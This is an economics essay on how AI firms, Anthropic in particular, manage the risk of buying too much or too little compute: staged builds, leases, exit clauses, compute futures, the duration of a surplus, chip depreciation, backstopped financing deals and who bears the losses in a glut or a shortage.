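Suppose each unit of capacity costs 10 and earns 20 if customers want it. If the firm builds ten units now, high demand fills all ten, for revenue of 200, and low demand fills two, for revenue of 40. The firm therefore makes a profit of 100 or a loss of 60. If the two outcomes are equally likely, its average profit is 20. If it builds only two units, its profit is 20 either way.

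The firm can instead pay 15 now for a site and power for all ten units, then buy chips at 8.5 per unit once it knows demand. Ten units still cost 100, but if demand is low, the firm buys chips for only two units. This plan is worth 54 on average.

| Plan | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Average | Average if delay costs 30% of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build ten units now | 100 | −60 | 20 | 20 |
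| Build two units now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Site and power for ten now, all chips later | 100 | 8 | 54 | 18 |
| Build two now, plus site and power for eight more | 100 | 8 | 54 | 30 |

The profit columns leave out any revenue lost while waiting for the chips. If waiting loses 30% of revenue, the staged plan is worth only 18, and building now is better. The two plans are worth the same when the loss is about 28%.

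The last plan avoids much of this loss. The firm will need two units whatever happens, so it gains nothing by delaying them. It should build those two now and keep the option to build the other eight later. With the same 30% loss on the later units, this plan is worth 30.

A firm that spent nothing until it knew demand would make 60 on average if it could then build at once. But it would have to wait for a site and power as well as chips. If that longer delay cost half its revenue, it would make nothing on average. Paying for the site in advance is worthwhile if the shorter delay saves more than 5% of revenue.

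The staged plans also assume that chips still cost 8.5 after good news arrives. A powered site gives a firm somewhere to put chips, but not the right to buy them at a known price. If every firm gets the same news and the price rises to 11, the last plan's value falls from 30 to 20, which is no better than building now.

### What firms use in practice

AI firms can make a wrong order less costly in several ways. Most of these pass some of the risk to someone else, who will usually want payment for it.

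| Tool | Example | Error it makes cheaper | Who takes on the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered sites without chips | Anthropic secures data centers early and orders chips later | Both: fewer idle chips, and a shorter wait if demand is high | The firm keeps the cost of the site; chip makers get later orders |
| Short leases | Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 | Both | The supplier, which has to find the next tenant |
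| Exit clauses | AEP Ohio's exit fee of three years' payments | Overbuilding | The supplier, or a utility's other customers |
| Subleasing | AI start-ups renting out servers they don't need | Overbuilding | The subtenant, though the first tenant usually still owes the rent |
| Customer minimums | Anthropic's discounts for multi-year commitments | Overbuilding | The customers |
| Compute futures | CME's planned contracts on chip rents | Overbuilding for sellers, underbuilding for buyers | Whoever takes the other side of the trade |

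The example's 15% for site and power is close to the real share. At 8% interest, a gigawatt site costs about $2 billion a year and its chips almost $9 billion, if Nvidia's $35 billion of equipment per gigawatt lasts five years and the other $15–25 billion of construction lasts 20. A firm that leaves the site empty for a year loses about a fifth of what it would lose if the chips were installed but idle. But the firm may have committed to the site for 20 years, so an empty site is a poor hedge if demand never arrives.

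Short leases cost much more per month than long contracts. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors found, five years under a long contract cost as much as 15 to 28 months of short leases. A firm that expects to need the capacity for longer than that should sign the long contract, unless it expects short-term rents to fall. Suppliers sometimes lose tenants. Anthropic, for example, decided not to renew its H200 lease with SpaceX.

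An exit clause lets a firm build early without paying for everything if demand is low. In the example, a firm that could order all ten units now and return eight for free would average 60, which is 40 more than without the clause. If the supplier had no other use for the returned units, it would lose 40 on average, so it would have to charge 40, the clause's full value to the firm. If the supplier could rent them to someone else for 6 each, it would lose only 16, and both sides could gain from a price between 16 and 40. Exit clauses are therefore most useful when the supplier can find new customers more easily than the firm can.

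This also explains why Anthropic would have had trouble getting cheap exit rights from its largest suppliers. If Anthropic left because the whole industry had too much compute, Google or Amazon would have few other customers for the machines, and Anthropic would have the same trouble subletting them. Anthropic's right to cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered is easier for a supplier to grant, but it protects Anthropic from late construction and not from weak demand.

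### Asking customers to commit

Anthropic's discounted contracts with fixed minimums pass some of the risk to its business customers, who can't cancel them, according to Kahn.

Suppose the firm in the example builds ten units now, but before building, it sells five of them at 18 each instead of 20 to customers who have to pay whether or not they use them. Its profit falls from 100 to 90 if demand is high, but its loss falls from 60 to 10 if demand is low, so its average profit doubles to 40.

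The customers lose what the firm gains, because when demand is low they pay 90 for capacity worth 40 to them. They may still agree because they fear being turned away in a shortage, or because they know their own needs better than the firm does. If they do know better, the firm also learns about demand from who signs, before it orders chips. AEP Ohio learned about demand in much the same way when it asked data center developers to sign long contracts and most of them left.

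A minimum purchase commitment protects Anthropic only if the customer can pay. An established bank will probably honor its contract in a slump, but an AI start-up that has promised to buy tokens may fail when demand falls. If customers sign for, say, three years, their contracts will also end before many of Anthropic's own obligations, since some of its power contracts run for 20 years.

### Compute futures

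A futures contract lets two parties fix a price today for a later month. If chip rents fall below that price, the seller collects the difference, and if they rise above it, the buyer does. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest US futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch contracts on October 5 for H100 and B200 rents and to list them up to 36 months ahead. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, about one chip's use for a month, and settles in cash.

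CME missed that date because it didn't have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gave the public 60 days from late August to respond and drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On October 23, CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). Nothing indicates that the contract had started trading by early December, so its volume appears to be zero.

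Other exchanges have had trouble too. In August, Duffy complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to remove the product, citing national security (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*). Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval for their contracts in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

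If the contracts do trade, they will work best alongside subleasing. Suppose a firm with spare H100s sells futures at $3 an hour. If a glut cuts rents to $1.50, it can sublet the chips for $1.50 and collect $1.50 on the futures. If rents rise to $4, it can sublet for $4 and pay $1 on the futures. Either way it gets $3. Buying futures protects a firm against a shortage, because its gain on the futures helps pay for short-term compute when rents rise.

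This protection is imperfect because the contract follows an index, which can move differently from the rents a firm pays or receives. Anthropic runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips, which the CME contracts don't cover. CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect also chose different price benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). A firm that sells the contract also has to pay its losses in cash as rents rise, possibly months before it collects the higher rent.

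Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that hedging would lower the cost of capital for AI (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). DRW backs Silicon Data, which publishes the indexes for CME's contracts, so Wilson stands to gain if firms use them. But the argument is reasonable, since a lender should charge less if a borrower's rental income is more certain. The market would have to be very large to make much difference. One gigawatt powers about 700,000 H100s, and hedging that capacity for a year would take 8.4 million contracts.

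### Could a hedge save a firm that bought too much?

Amodei told Patel that if he committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years and revenue came in at even $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

This claim is too strong for a shortfall of $200 billion. A right to cancel a fifth of the order would cover the shortfall. A large enough cash reserve would also cover it if it lasted only a year. Anthropic's cash at the end of September 2026 and the money from its share sale total slightly more than $200 billion. If revenue then grew by 25%, it would cover the next year's bill.

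The firm could not realistically collect $200 billion from futures. If rents fell by $1 an hour, it would need to have sold about 274 million contracts to collect that much. Those contracts would cover a year's rent on 23 million chips, about as many AI chips as JPMorgan expects the whole industry to ship in 2027. CME's contracts would also cover only three of the five years.

Amodei's remark is much more convincing if growth is 5x instead of 10x. Revenue would then be $250 billion, leaving a gap of $750 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together were spending that much on the AI buildout in 2026. Most companies that might promise to cover the gap also depend on AI demand, so they would be in trouble at the same time.

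A firm could survive that outcome if it had bought the right to build instead of the chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt-year, $1 trillion buys about 83 gigawatts. Sites and power for 83 gigawatts would cost roughly $167 billion a year. If each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in $3, as in Amodei's model, the firm would need about seven gigawatts of chips to earn $250 billion. Those chips would cost about $69 billion a year, including electricity. The firm's total bill would be about $236 billion, leaving only about $14 billion for research and staff.

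Nobody could carry out this plan at that scale soon, because it needs more data centers than SemiAnalysis expects to open worldwide in 2027. The firm would also have no guarantee of getting chips if demand did reach $1 trillion. Anthropic's buying strategy is close to this plan on a smaller scale, though.

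## How long would a surplus last, and who would pay for it?

A surplus of compute lasts until demand grows enough to fill it. If firms stop building, the wait in years is

*T* = ln(capacity / demand) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the factor by which demand grows each year. Suppose the industry has 150 gigawatts of capacity and customers for 100. The table shows how long the surplus would last and what the idle machines would cost in total, at the typical $12 billion per gigawatt-year.

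| Growth in demand | Time to fill the surplus | Cost of idle capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triples each year | 4.4 months | $118 billion |
| Doubles each year | 7 months | $187 billion |
| 50% a year | 12 months | $320 billion |
| 20% a year | 2.2 years | $712 billion |

The slower cases are more realistic for a large surplus, because firms usually end up with too much capacity when growth slows. The same slowdown then keeps the machines idle for longer.

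Firms can't stop building at once, because the sites and chips they ordered earlier keep arriving. If demand grows by a factor of *g* a year and capacity by a smaller factor *h*, the surplus lasts ln(capacity / demand) / (ln *g* − ln *h*) years. If capacity is 50% above demand and demand grows 60% a year, the surplus would last about ten months if building stopped, but about three years if capacity kept growing 40% a year.

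A surplus also shrinks as firms retire old chips. If they retired a fifth of all chips each year without replacing them, demand growing at 20% a year would fill the surplus in one year instead of 2.2. Retirements won't help much in 2027 or 2028, because most AI chips will be too new to retire. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculates that when the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger.

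### How long chips stay useful

AI chips can run for much longer than three years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, but that rate counts interruptions to training, including memory errors, most of which engineers can clear with a restart. Zeoli found that staff at an American supercomputing center replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on about two broken cards, but even a rate several times higher would leave most of a fleet working after six years.

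A chip's rental price falls long before the chip stops working. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02–1.58. Running one costs only about $0.40 an hour, so owners have good reason to keep old chips on the market, which can prolong a glut.

Falling rents also make a chip's early years its most valuable. If rent drops 20% a year, a chip that sits idle for the first two years of a six-year life loses 49% of the income it could have earned.

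A buyer's chance of surviving a glut depends partly on how soon its chips pay for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a $4.5 million rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including its share of the building, would pay for itself in about one year. That assumes the rack is fully used and rented at the prices cloud companies quote, which come to $6.6–10.1 million a year. At $12 million per megawatt-year, the same rack would bring in about $1.8 million a year and take almost three years to pay for itself.

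Resale offers less protection as chips age. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found from eBay prices that by March 2026 an A100 had dropped 84% from its original price, to $1,900, and the older V100 had dropped 99.4%, to $60. Even at the low end of its rental range, an A100 in use 70% of the time would earn about $3,800 a year after running costs, twice what the card sells for. Part of that income pays for the server and network that a bare card lacks. But a lender who seizes old chips and has to sell them quickly may get far less than their rental income would justify.

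Buildings and power connections lose value more slowly. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that data centers are 15- to 20-year assets. A building with a 20-year life that sits empty for two years loses only about a tenth of that life.

### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies deduct the cost of a chip from their profits gradually, over the years they expect to use it. This yearly charge is called depreciation. For a $40,000 chip, it is $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight.

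The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Burry thinks AI chips realistically last two to three years, according to the National Law Review, while Nvidia says its customers depreciate them over four to six years based on experience. The technology companies also disagree with each other. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it was retiring early. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs.

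Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that both companies could be right, because they may plan to replace their machines at different times. The evidence from old chips favors a longer life than Burry's estimate of two to three years. But Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove the company earned enough on it.

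Zeoli makes a better criticism, which holds even if six years is the right useful life for a chip. Companies record the same depreciation on a chip every year, although it earns most of its money early. A fast-growing fleet is full of young chips, so its profits look unusually high. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of the cash that chips earn when the fleet grows 75% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Reported margins would drop by about ten percentage points after a building boom, even if every chip stayed busy.

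A glut may also take a long time to show up as a write-down. Rajgopal explains that under American rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects the equipment to earn, undiscounted, is less than its book value. A new $40,000 chip that will earn $8,000 a year for five years would therefore not be written down, even though a buyer who wants a 10% return would pay only about $30,000 for it.

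### Who pays if Anthropic stops paying

Other companies have borrowed heavily to buy equipment and build data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of this debt. Most of it relies on a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the tenant stops paying. If Anthropic defaulted, its shareholders would lose first, but the company had more than $130 billion of cash in September 2026 and is not close to defaulting.

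The larger part of the debt is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who have three kinds of claim, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Backstop from Broadcom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
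| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes, and investors in asset-backed debt bought the A2 notes, according to The Paypers. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get only what remains after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid. The Paypers describes Broadcom's backstop as covering interest, but a limit that high makes sense only if it also covers the principal.

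The next table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. It leaves out missed interest and the cost of selling the racks.

| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
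| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The losses at any one time should be smaller than this, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Anthropic's payments then reduce the debt. But the racks would sell for much less in an industry-wide glut than if Anthropic had lost its customers to a rival.

The B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. If the A2 notes were completely safe and a default wiped out the B notes, that extra interest would compensate the B lenders for a 2.5% annual chance of default. They must therefore have thought a default was less likely than that, or expected to recover some of their money.

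A separate $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic pays the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents the buildings from their developers. The developers use the rent to repay their lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe the rent. If Fluidstack also failed, Google would cover part of the loss. After that, the developers would lose their stakes in the projects, and the lenders would have to rely on the value of the buildings.

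The terms differ from site to site. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has $3.2 billion of project debt. If the tenant misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Its support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. They charge 7.75% interest, which suggests that they see real risk even with Google involved.

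Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI growth, since investors committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But they lent $30 billion of the $34.5 billion with Broadcom's support, so the deal is weaker evidence that they would lend to Anthropic alone. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a later, larger deal, in which a second company will lease equipment to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom is supporting the resale value of that equipment up to the amount of the loans that have first claim on the equipment.

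Campbell and Pau of The Information call the earlier backstop a risky way for Broadcom to increase its sales. Nvidia has also helped finance its customers, but it has much more money than Broadcom to absorb a loss.

### When losses spread

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and a glut halves their value. If it paid from its profits, its shareholders lose $5 billion. If it borrowed $8 billion against the chips and has no other way to repay, its shareholders lose $2 billion and its lenders lose $3 billion.

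A surplus at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would mostly hurt shareholders, but these companies are borrowing more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

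The Bank also estimates that these companies' debts and commitments total slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies could lose far less than that in a glut, because they will use much of what they buy and will have to honor only some of the guarantees.

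Neoclouds and single-project companies have no other business from which to pay their lenders. Their loans usually run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does, according to Zeoli. A fall in market rents therefore doesn't hurt the lender as long as the customer keeps paying the agreed price. But a few AI labs are the customers behind many of these loans, so one lab's failure could cause losses on all of its projects at once.

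The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom, for example, would sell fewer chips and might also have to repay loans that its customers had used to buy earlier ones. Outsiders can't easily see how many such loans a supplier has promised to cover.

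Large losses on shares have not been enough to start such a chain. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, before prices partly recovered, and the Bank found little effect on other markets. It worries more about a larger fall, in which investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell government bonds to raise cash. That could raise borrowing costs for governments and companies unconnected to AI.

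Borrowers may already be paying for the buildout through higher interest rates, even without a glut. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years, about half financed externally, mostly with debt. Dylan Patel now expects $11 trillion of spending from 2024 through 2029, including $5 trillion of debt. He guessed that Meta might pay 8% instead of 5–6%, and that everyone else's rates would rise as much. The guess about everyone else goes too far, because part of Meta's increase could reflect lenders' doubts about Meta.

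### Electricity customers and the wider economy

Electricity customers can lose money when a utility builds for a data center that closes early. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and plans to recover it in equal annual payments over 30 years. If the data center closes after five years and pays an exit fee equal to three more years of payments, $733 million is still unpaid. Other customers may have to cover it unless a new user takes over the connection. MacCarthy thinks policymakers generally know how to prevent this, but they would have to require longer contracts or exit fees larger than the three years of payments AEP Ohio requires.

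In competitive markets such as Texas, however, the owners of unneeded power plants bear the loss, and customers may get cheaper electricity.

MacCarthy expects the end of the boom to damage the whole American economy. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI capital spending would reach $650 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP. If it fell by 40%, as American telecom spending did in two years, the direct loss would be 0.8% of GDP. Foreign suppliers would bear much of that loss, because the United States imports much of the equipment. After subtracting imports, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* attributes about 20% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to technology investment. A slump in building would therefore slow the economy noticeably. A deep recession would probably happen only if households also cut spending after losing money on shares, or if lenders cut off healthy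 companies.

### Who gains from a glut, and who loses from a shortage

When rents fall, customers gain most of what owners lose. Suppose firms build 150 gigawatts, but customers want only 100 at the full cost of $12 billion per gigawatt-year. Rents fall to $6 billion, and at that price customers take all 150. The owners lose $900 billion a year. The customers who would have paid full price save $600 billion, and the new customers, who value the compute at between $6 billion and $12 billion, gain another $150 billion. The economy is worse off by the remaining $150 billion, one-sixth of what the owners lose.

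Now suppose customers want 150 gigawatts at a price that covers full cost, but firms have built only 100. If demand responds to price in the same way, rents rise to $18 billion.

| Who | Yearly effect of building 50 GW too much | Yearly effect of building 50 GW too little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners of compute | Lose $900 billion | Gain $600 billion |
| Customers who buy in either case | Gain $600 billion | Lose $600 billion |
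| Customers who buy only if there is more capacity | Gain $150 billion | Lose $150 billion |
| Total | Loss of $150 billion | Loss of $150 billion |

The total losses are equal because the example assumes that demand follows a straight line. But in a surplus, the owners' $900 billion loss would show up in their accounts and perhaps in bankruptcies. In a shortage, owners would report record profits, and nobody would record the $150 billion that unserved customers would have gained.

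After a glut, people can afford compute that was too expensive for them before. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on V100s that cost $60 each when bought in batches. A university could build such a system for little money, though old chips use more electricity for the same work. AI labs would benefit less if they had signed long take-or-pay contracts, because they would keep paying the old price while rivals that had waited paid the lower one.

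Customers may lose more in a shortage than the example suggests. Dylan Patel argues that users have so far kept most of the value that AI models create. He says the trading firm Jane Street earns far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns by selling them to the firm. He gave no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he made the claim. If he is right, the revenue an AI lab loses in a shortage is a small fraction of what its customers lose.

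Some of the cost does reach the lab's accounts. If Anthropic paid $25–40 million per megawatt-year for its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and a long contract would have cost $12 million, then it paid $2.6–3.5 billion extra because it hadn't ordered enough earlier. Much of that probably went to a competitor, SpaceX.
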